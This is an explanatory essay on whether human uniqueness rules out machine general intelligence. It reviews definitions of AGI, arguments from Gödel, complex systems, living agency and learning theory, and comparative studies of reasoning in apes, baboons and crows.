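# Whether Human Uniqueness Is a Barrier to Machine General Intelligence

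## What is said to be unique, and what would make it a barrier

In debates about machine intelligence, human uniqueness is the idea that people have some mental power that nothing else has. Philosophers and theologians have attributed that power to reason, language and the soul. More recent writers often attribute it to general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Some people conclude that no machine could ever have general intelligence, and others that nobody should try to build one that does. Several large companies are trying to build one, and they call their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence.

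### General intelligence and AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. The book's definition, which makes no comparison with humans, requires a system to have some self-understanding and self-control and to be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

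Definitions have multiplied since, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several in current use. Under one, a machine qualifies if it can do most economically valuable work at or above the human level. Under another, common in surveys of experts, it must carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, such as on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and tests them with tasks adapted from human psychological tests. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and how much experience it needed. *AI Must Embrace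 Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises his definition.

Whether a machine counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition used. A program with no body could meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, yet be unable to do a plumber's job. A system that had absorbed most of the world's written knowledge might do a great deal of paid work but score badly on Chollet's measure because it learns new things very slowly. Breadth of ability is also distinct from level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general.

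"Human level" is an imprecise standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no definite reference point because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. As a practical measure, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting what share of them a system outperforms on each mental faculty. *The Relativity of AGI* also argues that humans are not general in any formal sense, because their competence fits the narrow range of tasks that their surroundings and culture have set them. But people plainly do have general intelligence as it is ordinarily defined, which covers many kinds of task, not every possible kind. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, so anyone who says that only humans have it needs to say how much is enough.

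Psychologists use "general intelligence" in an older, more technical sense, to mean the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do well on other mental tests if they do well on one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to the psychological research. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception because they take their ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition.

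AGI has so many definitions that an announcement of its arrival may convey very little. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

### Three claims, and the example of flight

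Three different claims go under the name of human uniqueness:

- Factual uniqueness: so far, only humans have general intelligence.
- Uniqueness in principle: nothing but a human could have it.
- A claim about conduct: nobody ought to give it to a machine.

Hendrycks and colleagues assert factual uniqueness when they call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. They show no sign of believing in uniqueness in principle, since their paper is meant to measure how far machines still have to go. Alan Turing distinguished the two in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. He proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. He answered the suggestion that someone should just try it with existing computers by saying that he was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well".

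Uniqueness in principle entails factual uniqueness, because if nothing else could have general intelligence then nothing else has it. Factual uniqueness does not entail uniqueness in principle, as the history of powered flight shows. For hundreds of millions of years only animals flew under their own power. Insects did it first, and pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately. Anyone in 1800 who said that only animals flew this way would have been right, but that was no reason to think machines could not. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* recounts that on 6 May 1896 Samuel Langley launched a 25-pound steam-driven craft with nobody aboard, and it travelled some 3,300 feet. The National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer* describes the Wright brothers' achievement on 17 December 1903 as the first controlled, sustained flight by a powered heavier-than-air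 machine with a pilot aboard.

Inferring "only animals could fly" from "only animals fly" requires a further premise, that flight depends on some feature animals have and no machine could have. In September 1901, five years after Langley's craft had flown, the astronomer Simon Newcomb came close to supplying that premise in *Is the Airship Coming?*. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. Flying animals seemed to face the same limit, since the largest was the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal. Muscle also had a flexibility that no known motor could match. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that lifting a man would take some new metal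 or new force.

Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but it applied only to exact scale copies, and builders could change the shape, lighten the engine and fly faster. The Wrights also didn't need anything like muscle, because their wings did not flap. Their example shows that a machine can have the same ability as an animal but achieve it in a different way.

Human uniqueness is a barrier to machine general intelligence if humans have something that general intelligence requires and machines cannot have. The candidates have included an immortal soul, a living body with needs of its own, and some process in the brain that no computer could carry out. If none of these meets both conditions, human uniqueness is only a fact about the present and may be temporary.

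The example of flight should not carry more weight than this. Newcomb himself warned that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference, and he had a good case to cite. Mathematicians tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, and eventually proved that the ancient problem has no solution. Flight is also easier to judge than general intelligence, because people on the beach in 1903 could tell that the machine flew without needing a definition of flying.

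The claim about conduct, that nobody should build a generally intelligent machine, is independent of whether anyone can. A ban on building one would not show that it is impossible. If anything, it would suggest that somebody thinks it is possible, since people rarely forbid what they think can't be done. If enough people accepted the claim and acted on it, no such machine would exist. That would be a barrier of a sort, but people would have created it and could remove it.

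### Intelligence, consciousness and moral worth

People who call humans unique may mean general intelligence, but they may also mean something else. An essay in the magazine Aeon distinguishes intelligence, consciousness and personhood, and attributes much of the misunderstanding to writers who conflate them. Consciousness in its simplest sense is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to see a sunset or suffer sunburn. A person, in the essay's sense, has both moral worth and moral responsibility, so others must respect a person's choices and may hold the person to account for them. Moral worth can also exist without responsibility, as with dogs, which most people think it wrong to torment but do not hold morally responsible for their actions.

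The ability to solve problems, the capacity to feel and moral worth can occur separately. A newborn baby feels pain and has full moral worth but solves hardly any problems. A chess program will sacrifice its queen to set a trap, but few people believe that it feels anything or that switching it off would wrong it. So a person can consistently hold that many animals feel as keenly as humans do and that only humans have general intelligence, or expect machines to outthink humans in every subject and still hold that only humans matter morally.

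Religious belief in human uniqueness need not rule out machine general intelligence. Theologians have variously understood the "image of God", the biblical phrase that sets people apart, as rationality, the capacity to love, or human righteousness before the Fall, according to Christianity Today's *What Is (Artificial) Intelligence?* (2025). A machine that reasons well would be compatible with the views based on love or righteousness, but harder to reconcile with the view based on rationality or with the theological objection that thinking is a function of the soul.

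Researchers who define AGI often leave consciousness out on purpose. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions and case studies of AGI in 2023 and concluded, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that a system need not be conscious or sentient to qualify. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean either superhuman intelligence or something else, such as having a soul or being conscious. The claim that general intelligence requires consciousness is another candidate for the missing premise, but it would need its own defence. Without it, proof that machines feel nothing would have no bearing on whether they are intelligent, and proof that a machine was generally intelligent would not establish that it had rights.

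### Difference of degree and difference of kind

Two minds differ in degree when one has more of something both have, such as memory, and in kind when one has something the other lacks. Charles Darwin held in 1871 that people differ from the higher animals only in degree. The *Aeon* essay describes a similar split over present-day AI. Some people, including Legg, see the gap between humans and machines as quantitative and expect more data and computing power to close it. Others see it as qualitative and doubt that it will close, because they think machines will always lack something, whether emotion, imagination or biology.

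René Descartes gave an early and influential statement of the difference in kind in his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637. He regarded animals as machines and thought that nobody could tell a real monkey from a machine with a monkey's organs and outward shape. But he argued that two tests would distinguish a machine in human shape from a real human.

One was flexible language. The machine might utter words in response to what someone did to it, asking what you want if you touch it in one place and crying out in pain if you touch it in another. But it could never arrange words in varied ways to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest human being can.

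Descartes also thought a machine could not succeed in every situation. It might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts, without understanding. He considered reason a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. He thought it impossible in practice for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with all the events of life.

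This test of range comes close to the modern definition of general intelligence, and Descartes conceded that machines might surpass people at particular tasks. His reasoning also depends on an estimate of how much a single mechanism can hold. Turing later pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so nobody has to build a new mechanism for each task. By Turing's figures, the computer then working at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states. This undercuts Descartes' estimate, but it does not show that any program amounts to reason.

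Even a difference in kind need not be a barrier. Birds can fly and a lump of metal cannot, but people have built metal aircraft. A difference of degree may also be impossible to close. Speed, for example, is a matter of degree, yet nothing with mass can reach the speed of light.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Showing that humans are unique in principle requires a theoretical argument, because repeated failures to build a generally intelligent machine do not prove that it is impossible. The argument would have to identify something machines must lack and show that general intelligence depends on it. A theoretical argument against this view can show that nothing known rules out a thinking machine, but that leaves open whether anyone will build one.

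Studies of animals can test factual uniqueness, the claim that only humans have general intelligence. Finding one other species that has it would refute this claim, and also uniqueness in principle, the claim that only humans could have it. Such studies also help to show whether human intelligence differs from that of other living things in degree or in kind. Even if every animal fell far short of us, machines might still achieve general intelligence, because engineers do not have to follow the routes that evolution took.

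Attempts to model the mind or copy a brain test whether a mechanism can reproduce human thinking. A full success would be very strong evidence that one can. A failure would be more ambiguous, because the theory might be wrong, the scan too coarse or the computer too small.

Machine performance can refute claims of both factual uniqueness and uniqueness in principle, if people agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. Without that agreement, it shows which particular abilities are no longer unique to humans, but people can still dispute whether a high score reflects the ability or a shortcut.

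Historical documents, psychological experiments and surveys bear on the charge that people resist the idea of machine intelligence because they feel it lowers their status. Turing gave this suspicion some support when he listed reasons for disbelief in 1950. Documents may show that a particular writer had that motive, and experiments may show how readily it arises in others. Neither can show that the resisters are mistaken, because someone who denies out of vanity that machines can think may still be right.

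Religious and moral objections mostly concern whether people should build a machine that thinks. The objection that making a mind would be "playing God" could, if sound, be a good reason to stop, but it has no bearing on whether the attempt would succeed. The theological objection, that thinking requires a soul and machines cannot have one, is a claim about what is possible, and those who make it have to defend it as such.

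## Theoretical arguments that human intelligence can or cannot be copied

Anyone who holds that general intelligence is unique to humans in principle has to name something that machines must lack. The usual argument on the other side starts from a working human brain, which everyone agrees is generally intelligent, and asks what would stop a machine from doing what it does:

1. Physical processes produce human intelligence.
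2. A machine can compute those processes accurately enough.
3. A machine that computes them accurately enough has the same abilities.
4. So a machine can have human general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

### The emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) applies this argument to the future. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that doing so will produce artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's. He concludes that, "absent defeaters", such intelligence will exist within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

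Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He thinks this is achievable because everything in the brain consists of very small physical processes, which a computer can simulate as closely as anyone likes.

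This claim is stronger than the one in the four-line argument, because someone could accept that machine general intelligence is possible but doubt that anyone will ever emulate a brain. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. This argument doesn't involve copying anything. A critic could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

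Objections to these arguments differ in how many machines they would rule out. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke. The proposed limit may be that no program could do the task, that any program would take too long, that no system could learn the task from data, that a given type of system can't represent what it would need to, or that crediting such a system with the ability is a category error. If no program could do the task, that rules out every digital computer, but perhaps not a machine that works on other principles. If no system could learn the task from data, someone might still build the machine in another way.

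### Objections to the claim that the brain is a machine

A critic can reject the first premise by holding that something nonphysical, such as a soul, takes part in thinking and changes what the brain does. If engineers could neither reproduce nor replace it, no machine could match a person. Chalmers considers this the most important objection left after he has answered the others. He is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness is not physical, but sees little evidence for the strong view that the objection needs. Even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a machine could not reproduce its role. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled while people know so little about the brain.

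Many present-day sceptics accept that the brain is physical but argue that a machine could not do what the brain does, or that nobody could build one that did.

### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of mathematical logic that the mind cannot be a machine. The mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, concerns formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences from them. A computer program that prints out mathematical theorems amounts to one, because it also follows fixed rules. The argument goes like this:

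1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything a human mathematician can prove, and that F is consistent, meaning that it never yields both a sentence and its negation.
2. Gödel's method produces a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
3. F cannot contain a proof of G. If it did, F could also verify that the proof exists, which amounts to proving the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent.
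4. So F contains no proof of G, which is just the condition for G to be true.
5. A human who follows these steps can see that G is true. The human has established something that F cannot prove, so F did not capture everything the human can do.

The method works on any consistent system that includes enough arithmetic. Lucas concluded that no machine can equal the mind.

The weak point is the assumption that F is consistent. Steps 2 to 4 show only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the human has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply to a similar argument in 1960.

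A mathematician may well know that a small, familiar system is consistent. But F is supposed to describe everything the mathematician can prove, and it might be very long and complicated. People have misjudged much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he believed were sound, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they led to a contradiction.

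People also have blind spots like the one Gödel found in formal systems. C. H. Whiteley, replying to Lucas in 1962, offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody thinks this makes Lucas less intelligent than his readers.

Turing had answered the argument before Lucas published it. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he pointed out that the argument depends on the machine never making mistakes, which intelligence does not require. His example was the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy was asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, and is said to have written down 483 at once. Gauss had presumably noticed that the numbers were evenly spaced and used a shortcut, since there are 14 of them and their average is 34.5. Turing then imagined a class that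 gets five such sums followed by a sixth in which one number breaks the pattern. Gauss might apply his shortcut without noticing and get the sum wrong, while duller children who added the numbers one at a time got it right.

A machine that takes shortcuts of this kind will also make mistakes. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it doesn't prevent a fallible machine from asserting G, as a fallible human does. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle after doing so. But a machine can check its work too. The belief that corrected human mathematics contains no hidden contradiction may well be right, but it is unproven.

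Even a sound version of the argument would rule out only digital computers and machines they could simulate. Penrose believes that the brain is physical and uses quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes. He makes a similar point about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that the brain does not work by following rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus allowed that it might be a different kind of machine, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's language models are networks of roughly that kind.

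The argument's relevance to general intelligence is also unclear. Most people could not follow Gödel's proof, let alone construct G for a complicated system, yet they are generally intelligent.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued in two editions of a book, and again in a recent paper, that no machine will ever have general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call their position a version of strict materialism, so they accept the first premise but object to the second. Computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of it. They contend that nobody will ever obtain such a model of the human mind.

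They contrast systems whose behaviour explicit equations can describe with what they call complex systems. In a complex system, the parts depend on one another, the system never settles into equilibrium, its behaviour depends on context, and the range of states it can be in is not stable. They regard a person living among other people as such a system, and conversation as one of its products.

Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument centres on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is repeatedly multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a single gambler can expect about as many bad rounds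 as good ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds the typical gambler has about 50 pence, but the average is about £13,000 because a few very lucky gamblers hold nearly all the money.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A program that has learned from past cases is guaranteed to perform well only if future cases come from the same statistical distribution. They argue that human life is not ergodic and keeps producing situations from outside the distribution of past cases, so good performance in training would not guarantee good performance later.

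However, the gamble has an exact mathematical model, which lets us calculate what happens to the typical player. A process can therefore be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and that real complex systems are different. But they would then also need to show that real complex systems have too little regularity for any model to exploit, and this does not follow from the definition of ergodicity. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that a program will fail, since people have no guarantee either when they start a new job or move to a foreign country.

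Landgrebe and Smith also reply to the emulation argument. Its defenders often appeal to a principle, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that an ordinary computer could not do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, and he described a quantum computer that could. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, and that a brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles that constantly exchange energy and information with their surroundings. They claim only that nobody can get all this information, not that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had it.

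They are surely right that nobody will measure the quantum state of every particle in a brain. But the second premise requires only that an emulation be accurate enough, and brains keep working through fevers, blows to the head and the steady loss of cells. However, Landgrebe and Smith note that drugs and diseases that disrupt only part of the brain's functioning can badly impair thought. Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation would need, and finding out will depend on attempts to model brains.

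They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a copy of a person's brain would not need to predict its environment to match that person, since people hold conversations without being able to forecast them.

William Rapaport reviewed Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. His main complaint is that the book uses "cannot" in two senses. It may mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but Rapaport argues that they support only the first.

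Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one can leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof of impossibility in the book. Landgrebe and Smith appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. The 2026 paper does little to answer this criticism. Landgrebe and Smith now say that their view is compatible with simulation in principle and that the models cannot be obtained in practice, but they still conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

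Rapaport also doubts that the models have to be anywhere near perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, for example in self-driving cars. Human drivers have never been that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents would be an improvement. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. It might do so without copying the brain, since a program can produce the same results as a person by a different procedure.

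The argument is meant to apply to all computers, including quantum computers and programs that learn. Landgrebe and Smith extend it to every machine, arguing that engineers would need a model to build any thinking device. This step seems the least convincing, because people often build things they cannot fully model. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith themselves include steam engines among their examples of systems too complex for exact mathematical analysis.

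### Living agency

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that only organisms can find truly new uses for things. Psychologists call the uses an object offers a particular agent its affordances. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what someone wants and what else is available.

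Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman hold that general intelligence depends on discovering new affordances, and that an algorithm can work only with possibilities someone has defined in advance. An organism is different, in their view, because it constantly builds and maintains itself, so it has goals of its own and things in its surroundings can help or hinder it. They conclude that the present algorithmic approach will not produce true AGI.

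Even if nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, it doesn't follow that no algorithm can find them. A short set of grammatical rules can generate sentences that nobody has listed. In the same way, a program that represents a screwdriver's length, stiffness and weight could try it out, in simulation or with a robot arm, on a problem the program's designers never considered. Roli and his colleagues could reply that any fixed description leaves out some property that may turn out to matter. That is true, but human senses also leave out a great deal. Rapaport, following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, argues that all thinking relies on partial models, and that an agent that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act.

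Having one's own goals is separate from being able to solve problems. An engineer who designs a bridge because her employer told her to uses as much intelligence as one who does it for love. If general intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve many kinds of problems, where the problems come from does not seem to matter. Goals and intelligence may still be linked if creatures that have to keep themselves alive learn things that others don't. That would be a reason to build machines with needs, which the argument from living agency does not rule out, since it applies at most to machines that only run algorithms.

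In their book, Landgrebe and Smith make the bolder claim that machines are not alive and that engineers could not make them alive, because every working part of an organism is itself a complex system. Rapaport questions the premise that machines are not alive. In Turing's day, many people thought "thinking machine" was a contradiction in terms because they defined machines as unthinking. Defining machines as lifeless would likewise not establish what people can build.

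Someone can believe that machines will always differ biologically from humans and still expect them to become generally intelligent. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that a central nervous system has to grow and that nobody can manufacture or simulate one, but he accepts that AI may surpass people on almost every measure. He argues that humans have an advantage because they feel pain, joy and love, which he thinks a sound ethics requires.

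### Copying behaviour without copying the mind

John Searle and Ned Block reject the third premise, or at least one reading of it. They argue that a perfect emulation of a brain might behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks a system that duplicated the brain's internal computations as well as its behaviour would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. He sets the dispute aside in his argument, however, by measuring intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave.

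If "abilities" is understood in that way, the third premise is hard to deny. An emulation that can learn a language, repair an engine and plan a wedding has those abilities, whatever happens inside it. Searle and Block's objection would then show that digital computers can't have minds, but not that they can't have general intelligence. People who think real intelligence requires understanding will reject this definition, and for them the objection still applies to general intelligence.

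### Learning human behaviour from data

Even if a program with human abilities is possible, people may have no practical way to find it. Optimists cite a 1989 theorem that a large enough simple neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it.

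In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program reproduces human behaviour. They claim to have proved that finding such a program by machine learning is hopeless in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from the true distribution of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors or bias. She may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program certainly exists, and the only restriction on her own program is that it must fit in her computer's memory.

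The standard Dr Ingenia has to meet is very low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in a given situation, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Her program has to beat guessing by only a small margin, and her method may fail to produce such a program on most attempts. Both the margin and the method's chance of success may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The method must also be tractable, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

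Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no such method exists, because it would solve another problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. That problem is to decide, given examples labeled 0 or 1, whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem belongs to a class for which no fast general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

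Suppose Dr Ingenia had a tractable method. Anyone could give it the labelled examples and test the program it produced on new ones. After enough repetitions, a program that clearly did better than chance would show that the labels were predictable, and if there were no such program, they almost certainly were not. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she cannot have such a method, and that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, however human they appear.

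Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof changes its assumption about where the examples come from. They initially come from human behaviour, but when the proof turns to Hirahara's problem, they can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's examples. Such a method would not solve his problem, so no contradiction would follow. The proof does establish that no tractable method can learn everything, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

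To show the mistake, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would apply equally to the trivial task of telling whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey.

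Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning system can have built-in tendencies that suit this structure, just as the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had tendencies that suited natural images. Children, whose brains evolution has shaped for the purpose, come to behave like the people around them within a few years, but they would be very bad at learning an arbitrary pattern of ones and zeros.

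Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including some whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know the method. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations on paper, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include what they write down. He adds that most of the algorithms people actually use may already have published code, which could also be in the training data. Proving that learning to behave like a human is intractable would first require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy does not claim that the proof is impossible to repair, or that the learning problem is tractable.

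His criticism seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It does not affect a more modest claim he shares with van Rooij and colleagues, that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

A repaired proof would still cover less than van Rooij and colleagues suggest. Dr Ingenia may use any method, but all she knows about people is what they do in various situations, so the theorem does not apply to an engineer who could also examine the wiring of a brain. It also concerns only machines that behave like humans. No result about copying human behaviour would rule out a machine that learns and solves many kinds of unfamiliar problem in ways that no person would.

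## Evidence from animal minds and from evolution

The claim that only humans have general intelligence is about animals as well as machines. Most researchers who study animal minds have agreed with Darwin that people differ from other animals only in degree. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, argue that the difference is one of kind. The two views are closer than they sound, since Darwin thought the difference was large. Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd*, quotes Darwin calling the gap between human minds and those of the most advanced apes "enormous".

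Penn and his colleagues accept that animals notice relations between things they can perceive, such as two shapes matching, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. A nest looks nothing like a doghouse, but the two play the same role. Penn and his colleagues think this ability helps explain language, logic, and our understanding of hidden causes and other minds. They also claim to have found "compelling evidence of an absence" of it in every other species.

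### Tests of animal reasoning

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recount in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that his owner was unknowingly giving him cues. Researchers who study animals have looked for simpler explanations of clever behaviour ever since.

In a common test of relational thinking, an animal has to match pairs of objects. If it is shown two identical objects, it should choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. If it is shown two different objects, it should choose the mismatched pair. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of this test. But an animal could also pass by choosing the pair with a similar amount of variety, without any idea of sameness.

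Joël Fagot and colleagues tested this explanation in 2001. Two baboons and two people saw a sample of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and had to choose the display with the same pattern. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. The experimenters then cut the sample to two icons. This hardly affected the people's performance, but the baboons fell to chance when the two icons differed, though they did as well as before when the icons matched. The variety explanation predicts this result. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 for identical icons however many there are, 4 for 16 different icons, and only 1 for two different icons, which is easier to confuse with 0.

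Other experiments test whether animals can work out an order. If Abe is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, a child can tell that Abe is taller than Charles. In 2004, Olga Lazareva and colleagues gave eight hooded crows a similar problem using five coloured cards, A to E. The crows learned that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, and then had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together. The simpler explanation is that a crow picks whichever card has earned it more rewards, so the experimenters gave the birds many extra trials with D and E, which made D the more rewarded card.

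After each choice, the crows saw a circle on the underside of the card. For one group the circles shrank steadily from A to E, and for the other they were all the same size. The crows that saw shrinking circles chose B, despite their many rewards for D, while the others chose at random or preferred D. Reward history therefore cannot explain the first group's choices, and Penn and colleagues agree that those crows probably had some mental picture of the whole series. They deny that this is logical reasoning, because the crows gave no sign of knowing which kinds of relation allow such an inference (such as "taller than") and which do not (such as "is a friend of"). This standard is demanding, since people often solve these problems by picturing a line, and few of them could explain what makes a relation transitive.

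Chimpanzees have done less well at using scale models than children, who can use them by the age of three. Valerie Kuhlmeier and colleagues let seven chimpanzees watch someone hide a miniature can of soda behind one of four objects in a model one-seventh the size of a real room or enclosure. The chimpanzees could then look for a real can in the full-sized space. When they got a reward only if they looked in the right place first, six of the seven did better than chance, but they might simply have matched each miniature object to the large one that resembled it. In a later experiment the four hiding places looked identical, so only their positions could help, and just two of the seven beat chance. Even those two may have memorised which spot in the model went with which spot in the full-sized space, because the four locations never changed.

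The best evidence that an ape can understand analogies comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah. In 1981 Douglas Gillan and colleagues reported that she judged a padlock and key to be related in the same way as a tin can and can opener. She also completed analogies between geometric shapes, but a later study found that she had been counting how many features changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading. Counting changes does not explain her success with padlocks and can openers, but nobody has repeated that result with Sarah or any other animal.

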